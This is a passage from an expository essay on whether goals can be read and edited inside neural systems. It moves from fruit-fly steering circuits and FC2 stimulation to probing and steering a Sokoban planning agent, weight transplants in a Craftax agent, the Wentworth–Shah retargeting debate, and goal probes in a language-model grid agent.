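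*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes the same comparison in terms of arrows. The right-turning neurons receive a copy of the heading arrow rotated 67.5° clockwise, and the left-turning neurons receive a copy rotated 67.5° anticlockwise. Each group adds the goal arrow to its copy, and the fly turns towards the side with the longer sum. If the goal arrow and the rotated copy each have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, their sum has length 2cos(θ/2).

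Suppose the goal is 90°, or due east, with angles measured clockwise from north. For a fly heading 30°, the right-turning group's copy points to 97.5°, only 7.5° from the goal, so its total is 2.00. The left-turning group's copy points to 322.5°, which is 127.5° from the goal, so its total is 0.88. The right-turning group has the larger total, so the fly turns right. For a fly heading 150°, the totals are swapped, and it turns left.

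| Heading | Goal | Right-turning total | Left-turning total | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 90° | 2.00 | 0.88 | Right |
| 150° | 90° | 0.88 | 2.00 | Left |
| 90° | 90° | 1.66 | 1.66 | None |
| 270° | 90° | 1.11 | 1.11 | None |
| 30° | 330° | 0.88 | 2.00 | Left |

In the last row, changing the goal while the heading stays at 30° also reverses the turn. In the row for 270°, the fly faces directly away from its goal and gets no signal to turn, which is a weakness in the scheme. Any small deviation would start a turn, but the model still predicts that the turn would be slow. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly when they face the wrong way. They attribute this to another group of cells, PFL2, which is most active then. When they activated PFL2 neurons, flies turned, but often in an unpredictable direction. PFL2 therefore seems to affect how fast the fly turns rather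 than which way.

Disabling parts of the circuit gives further evidence that flies use it. Mussells Pires and colleagues trained flies to remember the direction of a wind after it had stopped. Flies with silenced EPG neurons could still face into the wind while it blew, but they did not keep to its direction afterwards. Blocking the output of roughly ten of the 24 PFL3 neurons had a smaller effect. These flies kept to between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six wind directions than control flies did, which is about the reduction the model predicts when that many neurons are blocked.

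### Moving the goal signal with a laser

If the FC2 bump signals the goal direction to the rest of the circuit, moving it should change the fly's course. Mussells Pires and colleagues genetically modified 16 flies so that light would activate their FC2 neurons. They then aimed a laser at one of two sites separated by about half the width of the fan-shaped body, which corresponds to a difference of about 180° in goal direction. Each recording had five 30-second trials at each site, alternating between the two, with 60 seconds between trials. Ten control flies received the same laser light but lacked the light-sensitive protein.

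The modified flies tended to settle on one heading for each site. The two headings differed by 166° on average, close to the 173° that the researchers predicted from the laser's exact positions. A statistical test for agreement with the prediction gave p = 0.0015 for the modified flies and p = 0.93 for the controls. The modified flies also walked faster when facing the predicted direction, so the signal affected their speed as well as their turning.

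The two sites always alternated, so a fly that turned round whenever the laser came on could produce a similar difference. But flies took longer to reach the predicted heading when they started further from it, which suggests that they turned until they reached a particular direction. Adding a third site, or choosing the site at random, would test this more directly.

The experimenters' control over direction was also incomplete. Each fly's compass has its own offset from the outside world, so stimulating the same site sent different flies in different directions relative to the bar. Mussells Pires and colleagues could predict the angle between a fly's two headings, but not the headings themselves. To send a new fly east, they would first have to see where it went when they stimulated a known site.

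The stimulation was artificial. The laser drove a whole patch of cells for half a minute, in flies that were tethered and heated. Activity fell in the FC2 cells outside the patch, most in those furthest away, so the result still resembled a single bump. There is also some evidence that natural FC2 signals work the same way. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, recorded FC2 neurons in flies that were choosing their own direction. The bump moved several seconds before the fly turned, a delay similar to the one seen when a laser moves the bump.

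### One signal, opposite turns

Mussells Pires and colleagues also redirected flies by stimulating their PFL3 neurons. When they aimed the laser at the ends of these neurons on one side of the brain for two seconds, the fly turned towards that side in 92% of trials. Stimulating PFL1 neurons, which look similar but have different connections, did not have this effect.

So redirection alone cannot distinguish FC2 from PFL3, but testing the fly from different starting headings should. Extra activity on the right side of PFL3 promotes a right turn whether the fly is heading 30° or 150°, which takes it towards 90° in the first case and away from 90° in the second. An FC2 bump at 90° should make the fly turn right from 30° and left from 150°, and stop turning at 90° in both cases. The same FC2 state would then lead to the same outcome through different behaviours, as Ward's test requires.

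The moving-bar trials show this pattern in normal activity. The bar jumped left in some trials and right in others, and the flies turned in opposite directions to get back on course while the FC2 bump stayed in the same place. The laser experiment adds evidence that the bump's position causes the fly's choice of direction. Researchers could combine the two experiments by holding the bump in place with the laser and then moving the bar to either side.

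The flies settled on a direction, which is also evidence that the laser did not fix their sense of their own heading at the wrong value. If it had, turning could not have brought that sensed heading into line with the goal, and the flies should have kept turning. The FC2 signal could still be a belief that something worth reaching lies in that direction, rather than a goal. The maze edits left the same ambiguity.

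### Whether the direction is a goal or a setpoint

A setpoint is the target value for a quantity that a control system regulates, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. Westeinde and colleagues compare the fly's circuit to a servomechanism, a device that measures how far something has rotated from a target angle and turns it back. In this comparison, the FC2 bump is a setpoint for the fly's heading.

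Researchers usually call the direction a goal because flies return to it after a disturbance. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) rotated the virtual surroundings of 19 flies by 90° every hour for at least six days, and they call the flies' preferred direction a goal because the flies repeatedly corrected for these rotations. But a thermostat also corrects for disturbances, so this evidence cannot rule out that the direction is only a setpoint.

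Ward's condition doesn't rule out a thermostat either. If a thermostat controls both a heater and an air conditioner, setting the dial to 20°C turns on the heater in a cold room and the air conditioner in a hot one, so one setting produces the same outcome through different behaviours. Anyone who accepts that the dial represents a temperature can accept that the FC2 bump represents a goal in the same modest sense. Denying that the dial represents a temperature requires a stricter condition, such as the requirement in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that the agent choose its behaviour by predicting outcomes. The steering circuit does not seem to meet that requirement, because comparing two angles doesn't involve prediction.

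A direction would look more like part of a goal if the fly chose it to get something else. Siliciano and colleagues tested flies in the dark with a virtual corridor of apple cider vinegar odor, which attracts them. The flies followed the edge of the corridor, repeatedly walking out into clean air and coming back. The only cue outside was the wind, so they could not smell their way back. *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* points out that a chain of reflexes may be enough to guide an animal to a target it can sense, but that the animal needs an explicit goal representation to reach a remembered target. In six flies, the FC2 bump pointed towards the edge before the fly turned back. Silencing FC2 neurons made successful returns less common.

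The flies also changed direction with experience. After following an edge that slanted one way, most of them missed a second stretch that slanted the other way. They did better after one training session in which the smell appeared whenever they walked in the direction they would need. Unlike a thermostat's setting, the direction therefore depends on what the fly has learnt about reaching the smell.

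However, the flies seemed to remember only a direction, not a place. When Siliciano and colleagues removed the corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept going the same way for hundreds of millimetres. An animal trying to reach a remembered place should have stopped and searched there. Inside the smell, the FC2 bump followed the fly's current heading, so its position does not always indicate a goal. FC2 activity on these trips looks like a setpoint that some other process adjusts to help the fly find the smell. That other process is a better candidate for representing the goal of reaching the smell.

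Nanni and Lee (2026), in *How the fly holds a single goal*, also argue that the fly's goal is set outside FC2. They used a map of the connections in a fly's brain to ask whether FC2 could select one of two competing goals. The cells that probably inhibit FC2 neurons affect all of them about equally, and FC2 neurons lack the local excitation that the fly's compass uses to settle on one heading. When Nanni and Lee gave their main model two equal goals, two bumps of activity remained, with 45% and 55% of the total. They conclude that FC2 refines a goal that it receives from other cells. They did no experiments on live flies, and they accept that a different kind of inhibition, if very strong, could in principle select one goal.

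Other evidence suggests that the goal is stored outside FC2 activity. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same. Weisman and colleagues found that flies resumed roughly their old direction after 12 hours in darkness without the bar. Their direction changed by an average of 28.6° over these nights and 23.9° over nights when the bar stayed on. Choosing a direction at random would have given an average change of about 90°. Weisman and colleagues do not know where the fly stores this long-term direction, or whether it depends on the same circuit.

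If the goal is stored elsewhere, the laser may have overridden it without replacing it, and the fly should return to its old course once the laser moves away. The stimulation experiment could not test this. The researchers did not analyse where the flies went between trials, because even the weak laser light they used for imaging seemed to activate some FC2 neurons during those periods.

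## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be edited

Researchers have also edited the planned route of a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network followed the new route to finish the same puzzle.

### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid, here 8×8 squares, and must push four boxes onto four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target stays there, and the level becomes impossible. Researchers often use the game to study planning because a single early mistake can make a level impossible.

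The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The memory has three layers, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square, and the network updates all of them three times before every move. It has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step.

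Guez and colleagues found that the agent solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move. This looks like planning, but a good set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan in the agent's memory (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### Reading the plan from the agent's memory

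They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each probe can also predict "never", and its only input is the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer.

Both facts depend on what the agent does later, sometimes much later. In the middle layer, the probes for box pushes had F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given only the raw input for the same square scored at most 0.31. That is a weak baseline, since one square contains no information about the walls around it, but probes given a 3×3 patch of the board still scored only about 0.4.

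When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they often changed when the first attempt ran into an obstacle. The agent also needed more time for longer paths. In some levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three extra steps when it was 14 squares long.

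### Closing one route and opening another

To test whether the agent uses these paths, Bush and colleagues edited them, using the probes' own vectors as steering vectors. To mark a square as "never" or "down", for example, they took the square's 32 numbers and added the vector that the probe uses to detect that answer.

The test levels each have a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has to walk to the part of the board where the boxes and targets are. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route. The unedited agent takes the short route in both kinds of level.

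Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step of the game. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, and kept adding it until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They tested the edits on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five sets of probes.

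| Layer edited | Agent routes, trained probes | Agent routes, random probes | Box routes, trained probes | Box routes, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained probes did much better on average, but the random ones varied widely on agent routes in layer 3. Their success rate there averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five random sets succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Adding an arbitrary vector along the short route can therefore be enough to keep the agent off it. The result for box routes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because the random vectors almost never worked there.

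When Bush and colleagues used the direction vector without the "never" vectors, the edits worked less often, and success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. So the high scores for agent routes depend heavily on closing the short route.

### Why the decoded plan matters

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit changed the plan decoded by the probes as well as the agent's behaviour. After four steps, the arrows followed the short route in the unedited game and the long route in the edited one, where they also covered squares that the researchers had not edited. If the edit had only forced the agent's first step, as a shove would, there would be no reason for the network to fill in the rest of the route.

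This evidence has a weakness. The probes predict what the agent will do, so once it is on the long route for any reason, even because it was pushed there, the arrows should follow that route. Decoding the plan before the agent had moved would help rule out this explanation.

Bush and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment on 200 levels that the agent never solves without extra time, because it pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor and shuts itself out. They added a vector for the agent stepping into the corridor, but did not edit the plan for the box. This edit was highly successful in layer 2, where it led the agent to move the box out of the way and solve the level. A simple pull towards the corridor would not explain why the agent dealt with the box differently. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects a conflict between the step it now plans to take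 and the push it had planned before.

### How the network builds and chooses a plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested similar edits on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Using the probe to edit the agent's internal state changed its action as intended in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, the edit worked for at least one alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level.

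Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 20.7% of cases, even by the more generous count, although Bush and colleagues had found this kind of edit easier. The difference probably comes from the levels used. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes, and relies on the plan for its own steps when the box plan doesn't determine where it should go. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent chooses its route before it reaches any boxes.

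A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that the plan could be read without probes. Of the 96 channels in the agent's memory, 59 carry planned paths. A channel for "box right", for example, is highly active at squares where the agent will push a box to the right. When the researchers stopped these 59 channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

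They also worked out how the paths grow. The network's kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, start paths next to boxes and targets and extend them square by square. The kernels give more weight to continuing straight than to turning. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path that has hit a dead end and erase it, so that another path can develop. When the researchers made these negative values positive in one level, the network planned a path straight through a wall.

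It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it scores several plans and picks the best, but they had low confidence in this negative result. The 2025 paper describes a simpler process in which two paths that would push a box in different directions from the same square suppress each other, and the more active one wins.

Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished paths, 13 and seven squares long, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares instead, the network chose the shorter one. It therefore seems to favour whichever path connects first and most strongly, without comparing their lengths.

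Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless say the agent has a learned value function, and they call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The word "value" seems too strong for a contest that ignores the cost of extra steps, which the agent's training penalised. But the network does more than react to the board. It computes where pushes would take a box and discards paths that fail, which is at least a limited form of prediction.

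### A new route to the same end

The Sokoban edits changed the agent's route but not its destination, like setting a satnav to avoid motorways rather than entering a new address. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if every box still ended up on a target, so an edit that gave the agent a different goal would have counted as a failure.

The results are good evidence that the agent represents a plan. The path states predict what it will do, editing them changes what it does, and the network extends them in sensible ways. However, the "never" edit might work by making the short route seem blocked. Walls also suppress paths, so the agent could be planning normally with a false belief about the board. Checking whether probes for walls give the same reading before and after the edit would help distinguish a changed plan from a false belief.

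Parts of the plan may also represent small subgoals. To push a box right, the agent has to stand to the left of it, and how it gets there depends on where it starts. A state for "push this box right" could therefore produce the same outcome through different moves, as Ward's test requires. The network has the channels needed for this, since those for the agent's movements receive the planned box paths and also find a route from the agent to the box. A direct test would edit in the same push each time while changing the agent's starting square.

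By contrast, the last channels before the output encode only the agent's next move, which makes them triggers in Ward's sense. Editing them changed the agent's action as intended 99.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the channels that carry box paths. This rate measures whether the agent makes a particular move, so it tends to be higher for states close to the output. A higher rate is therefore not stronger evidence of a goal.

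A larger subgoal would be getting a box to a particular target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, but using it to edit the agent's state worked at most 13.2% of the time. The probe's F1 was only 54.3%, so the network may store this information in a form that the probe missed. The network may also not represent the target separately, because a box's planned path already determines which target it will reach.

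Something outside the edited states seems to keep the agent working towards the targets. The 2024 edits tended to fail when they would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually abandoned an inefficient plan and found a better one. An agent whose goal had changed would have had no reason to go back. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they edited only one square at a time, so contradictory information on other squares may simply have confused the network.

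The agent's goal may be in its weights, like the maze mouse's pursuit of cheese, since every training level had the same objective. The kernels that start paths at targets could be enough to encode that goal. *Searching for Goals*, a post about an agent in a more complex game, says of the Sokoban agent that "the environment is such that re-targeting is infeasible".

This partly supports both Wentworth and Shah in their argument about retargeting a search. The kernels that extend a path would help move a box to any square, as Wentworth would expect of a general-purpose search. The kernels that start paths at targets suit only one goal, which is the kind of shortcut that worried Shah.

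Some of the agent's channels mark where the targets are, and copying such a mark onto an empty square might make the agent push a box there. But as with the edit to channel 55 in the maze, this edit might only give the agent a false belief, in this case that the square is a target.

Changing the agent's end would take a fixed edit that works in every level, such as one that makes the agent line up all the boxes against the left-hand wall. Probes for the walls, boxes and targets should give the same readings as before. The experimenter could then block the agent's route with a new wall. The agent should look for another way to get the boxes to the left-hand wall if the edit changed its end, or to the targets if the edit changed only its route. If the end is in the weights, there may be no such edit to the activations, and researchers would have to edit the weights.

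## A Craftax agent redirected through its weights but not its activations

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post also published as *Searching for Goals*, describes an attempt to redirect an agent that has many different things to do, unlike the Sokoban agent. Editing the agent's activations failed, but editing its weights made it pursue new targets. The author calls the research preliminary and says it was inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search.

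### An agent with many things to do

Craftax is a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). The player has to find food and water, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. It earns between 1 and 8 points for each of 65 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, but only the first time it completes that achievement in an episode.

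Many achievements depend on others. The agent needs a stone pickaxe to gather coal, a wooden pickaxe to get the stone for it, and wood and a crafting table to make the wooden pickaxe. The author chose Craftax hoping that these dependencies would lead training to produce a general ability to reason towards goals and subgoals, which an experimenter could then direct towards a different goal.

The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it has only about 5 million weights. It trained for a billion steps. Its input is a buffer of past observations, which gives it some memory. Each observation lists the contents of the squares around the agent, its inventory, and its health.

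### Why the probes needed a baseline

The author trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The author planned to steer the agent with the probes' vectors, much as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. The probes were accurate, but probes that received only the raw observation were about as accurate. Steering with the vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

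Bush and colleagues compare probes on the agent's activations with probes on the raw observation because a probe on the activations can succeed in two ways. The network may have already worked out what the agent will do, or the probe may have learnt to work it out itself. A probe on the raw observation can succeed only in the second way. In Craftax, this is often easy. If the agent has no wood and is standing next to a tree, the next item it gathers will probably be wood, and a probe can predict that from the observation alone. In Sokoban, the probes on the activations did far better than those on the raw observation, so the network must have already worked out much of what they predicted.

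The comparison is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the Craftax agent does not appear to represent explicit goals in its activations. If someone takes an umbrella whenever it rains, a neighbour can predict this by looking out of the window, but the person still intends to take the umbrella. Similarly, if the agent's goal depends only on what it currently sees, a probe on the observation could predict the goal even if the network also had a state that represented it. The probes therefore provide no evidence for a goal state, but little evidence against one. A more informative test would use cases where the agent sees the same thing but acts differently because of what happened earlier.

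The failed steering is better evidence against a goal state, but the author accepts that another technique might have worked. A network's target can be easy to read in one place and easier to change in another, as Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a transformer to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured squares in a particular order, without telling it the order. Probes could read an agent's current subgoal from the middle layers onwards, but edits worked best near the middle. The edits had the form

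h' = h + U_g h

where h is the list of activations and U_g is a matrix trained to make the network head for subgoal g. Unlike adding a steering vector, this changes the activations by an amount that depends on what they already are. By switching between matrices, Kobayashi and colleagues got the network to complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not appeared in training.

Two differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their edits on examples of the behaviour they wanted, a more powerful method than reusing a probe's vector. Their network also had to infer a hidden subgoal to predict the next move well, whereas the Craftax agent could often choose the right action based on what was in front of it.

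### Transplanting the weights that changed most

The author then tried editing the weights, in case the agent's goals were built into them. The method comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, who copied small sets of weights from a fine-tuned model, one that has had further training on a particular task, into the original. For each weight,

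w_new = m × w_tuned + (1 − m) × w_original

where m is 1 if the researchers transplant that weight and 0 if they leave it alone.

In Craftax, the author trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for example one given only for killing cows. This training penalised changes to the weights. The author then ranked the weights by how much they had changed, copied only those that had changed most into the original agent, and measured the reward it earned over 1,000 episodes.

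The author did this for 12 rewards, each for one task: hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; or placing stone on water or lava. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned one.

The penalty encouraged the training to change few weights, which makes the small number of changed weights less informative. Panigrahi and colleagues found that with one common training method, small transplants worked well only with a penalty of this kind. Reinforcement learning may also leave many weights unchanged without such a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a language model in which 72% of the weights never changed. So a small set of changed weights need not be where a goal is stored.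 The Craftax result still suggests that the original agent already had most of what it needed to hunt cows or make torches.

However, the choice of weights was not arbitrary. The author repeated the fine-tuning five times for each reward, using different game worlds, and many of the same weights ranked in the top 25,000 each time. If each run had picked its 25,000 weights at random, the expected number common to all five would be 5,000,000 × 0.005⁵, or about 0.00002. But all the runs started from the same agent, so the overlap may partly reflect weights that are easy to change whatever the reward.

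The sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons had much in common, which makes sense because both tasks involve exploring, fighting and staying alive. This suggests that the changes depend on the task, but the shared weights could be for fighting rather than for any goal. It would also help to know whether the weights for hunting cows improve the agent's score at gathering coal. If they do, part of the improvement may come from something general, such as surviving longer.

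### Reflexes or a general slot for goals

The author thinks that the transplants strengthened reflexes the agent already had. On this reading, fine-tuning the agent to gather coal makes it respond more strongly to situations in which it can get coal, and a separate set of weights does the same for cows. The agent has no general slot into which an experimenter could write any target, including one for which it has no existing reflex.

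The author also considers whether the weights instead evaluate how attractive each action is for a particular goal. The author calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent has editable goal-related information, but doubts that any such evaluation involves long-term planning.

A reflex in this sense is more flexible than what Ward calls a trigger. Cows turn up in different places, so an agent that hunts them has to move differently each time. What it may lack is any representation of the cow as an aim when no cow is in view. (On the view that having a goal is only a pattern of dispositions, this might not matter.)

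A chain of reflexes could be enough to make a torch, even though the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. The agent might chop a tree when it has no wood, place a table when it has wood but no table, and mine any coal it sees when it has the right pickaxe. Ordinary training rewards the first instance of each of these steps, so fine-tuning might only have to strengthen a few of them. The agent would then make torches reliably without representing a torch while it was chopping the tree.

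The author also transplanted the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any that both sets changed. The agent mostly pursued both rewards. Reflexes could easily produce this result, because reflexes for cows and coal respond to different things and seldom compete. Abel and Ho's point about combining goals suggests a better test. An agent planning to make both torches and arrows should gather enough wood for both before walking back to the table, whereas one with two sets of reflexes might go back as soon as it had enough for either.

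The overlaps give some evidence against a general slot. If one existed, we might expect every new reward to change mostly the same weights, by different amounts. Instead, the overlap varied with how similar the tasks were. This evidence is fairly weak, because fine-tuning could increase reward through changes that bypass a slot even if the agent had one.

### A target that training never rewarded

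None of the 12 targets was completely new to the agent. Ten of the new rewards match achievements it had earned points for in its original training. The other two are for placing stone on water or lava, which the author describes as useful for getting around and exploring. These tasks are less familiar, but Matthews and colleagues list placing a stone as an achievement, so the agent had earned points for part of them too.

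A better target would be something the agent could easily do but was never rewarded for in its original training, such as walking to the nearest patch of sand and staying there. If a transplant made the agent do this, it would be evidence against the claim that the method works only for goals acquired in that training. It would not show that the agent has a general slot for goals, because the 50 million steps of fine-tuning could have created a new reflex for sand.

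The number of weights changed and the amount of training needed would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent learnt to go to sand almost at once, and changing a few hundred weights was enough, the new behaviour would be more likely to have reused something general. If learning this took far longer than learning to gather coal, a new reflex would be more likely.

The best evidence for a general slot would be an edit that worked without any training on its target. Researchers could look for a rule relating 11 of the targets to their weight changes, use it to construct the edit for the twelfth, and test whether the agent then pursues that target. The redirection criterion already requires a fixed rule of this kind, though for internal states rather than weights. The Craftax transplants do well on the criterion's other requirement, since each one works across many different game worlds.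 But finding each edit took a new round of training, so there is no rule yet for producing the next one.

### Whether shortcuts survive a change of goal

The Craftax agent illustrates an objection raised in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A search may rely on heuristics (rules of thumb about which options to examine first) that suit only one goal, in which case changing the stated target would leave most of what guides the search unchanged.

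Shah made this point using A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* repeatedly examines the option with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the cost still to come. To retarget A*, Shah argued, one would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and it is unclear how to do that for a complicated goal.

Suppose a corridor has 11 squares, numbered 0 to 10, and the search starts at square 5. Someone moves the target from square 10 to square 0, but h still estimates the distance to square 10. Square 6 has f = 1 + 4 = 5, and square 4 has f = 1 + 6 = 7, so the search examines square 6 first. Squares 7 to 10 also have f = 5, so it goes all the way to the wrong end before it tries square 4. It examines ten squares instead of five to find the target. In a corridor this only wastes time, but in a game with many options at every step,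 the search could run out of time before it found anything useful.

The commenter who gave the Stockfish example added that its stored table of endgame results would also be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, and would probably have to be recomputed from scratch. They also expected specialised heuristics to multiply the speed of a search rather than add a little to it, so general-purpose systems might be unable to compete.

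Wentworth gave two main replies, which he set out more fully in *What's General-Purpose Search*. The first is that a system can generate new heuristics as it needs them by solving an easier version of a problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic. In the corridor, a system that calculated h from the current target would go straight to square 0. The second is his point that many heuristics depend on the environment and not the goal, which he extends to everyday planning. Someone with very little free time should start by finding a gap in their calendar, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the shops.

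Both kinds of heuristic are plausible in Craftax. Eating before health runs low helps with nearly every achievement, as Wentworth would expect. Approaching every cow is much less useful for an agent meant to gather iron. If the author's reading is right, the Craftax agent relies heavily on heuristics of the second kind, and there may be no search behind them to retarget.

Wentworth largely accepted that specialised heuristics can be much faster, but replied that systems which depend on them will not be AGIs (AI systems with broad abilities), and that AGIs will account for most of the risk of catastrophe. The commenter answered that even general systems are much better at some tasks than others, so a retargeted system might pursue its new goal badly. Shah eventually agreed that his objection about the inefficiency of search did not clearly apply to a system that breaks a problem into smaller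 ones and runs the same search on each, if researchers change only the overall goal. But he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to what they were trained on.

The Craftax agent is weak evidence for which of them is right about more capable systems. Wentworth argues that training favours a general search when a system faces many kinds of problems, because one compact procedure can replace many specialised ones. Craftax poses varied problems, but its scoring never changes and nobody gives the agent a new goal, so a large collection of reflexes can do well. Training a similar agent with a different stated target in each episode would test Wentworth's argument more fairly.

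The post suggests that even without a general slot, people might be able to retarget agents built on large language models, because these agents may already have learnt goals about anything we would want them to pursue. A large enough set of learnt goals could do most of what a general slot does, provided that someone can find the right one.

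## Agents whose target can be read but not easily changed

A language-model agent's target is easy to change by rewriting the prompt but much harder to change inside the network, even when probes can find it there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small grids drawn in text.

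Each grid has walls, open squares, an A for the agent and a G for the square it has to reach. At every step, the prompt shows the whole grid, and the model writes out some reasoning, then answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". The share of its moves that followed a shortest route was 97.3% on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids.

### Decoding a map of the grid

Language models process text in units called tokens, and here each square of the grid was one token. Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained probes to label any square as agent, goal, wall or open. A probe received the activations and the square's coordinates, so running it on every square produced a map.

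On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe (a small neural network) labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. That doesn't follow, because this linear probe could not have drawn an accurate map however the model stored the grid. Its score for a label c is

s_c = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

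where h is the list of activations, x and y are the square's coordinates, and the other letters are fitted numbers. The activations and the coordinates are in separate terms, so changing the activations raises or lowers the score for "goal" by the same amount at every square.

Suppose the goal is at square P and square Q is open in one grid, and the reverse is true in another. To label both grids correctly, the probe would have to favour "goal" over "open" more strongly at P than at Q in the first grid, and less strongly in the second. But that difference depends only on the squares' coordinates, so it is the same in both grids. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

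The non-linear probe found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled many neighbouring squares as goals. The training method may explain some of these false labels. Each grid has only one goal, so Arghal and colleagues repeated the rarer examples until all labels were equally common, which encourages a probe to label ambiguous squares as goals. The square that the probe rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on 15×15 grids.

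### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

An agent with a wrong idea of the grid can make a bad move while still trying to reach the goal. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at every step and checked whether the agent's move followed a shortest route on it. On average, 82.5% of all moves did, and so did 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

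However, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% were optimal on the real grid. If the agent acted on the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the probe had to name one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, so some of this improvement is automatic.

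The 57.9% also needs a baseline, because a mistaken move can happen to be optimal on an inaccurate map. In the densest grids, which have no loops and so only one optimal move at each square, the figure was 37.4%. A random choice among four moves would match that move 25% of the time. Repeating the test with maps decoded from other grids would show how much luck contributes.

Some mistakes probably have nothing to do with the map. In grids with a key but no door for it to open, 75% of the agent's mistakes took it towards the key.

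### Moving the goal in the activations

Even a perfect decoded map would not show that the network uses the information, as Harding's condition requires, so Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids of a pair, and the model chose an optimal move in each before patching.

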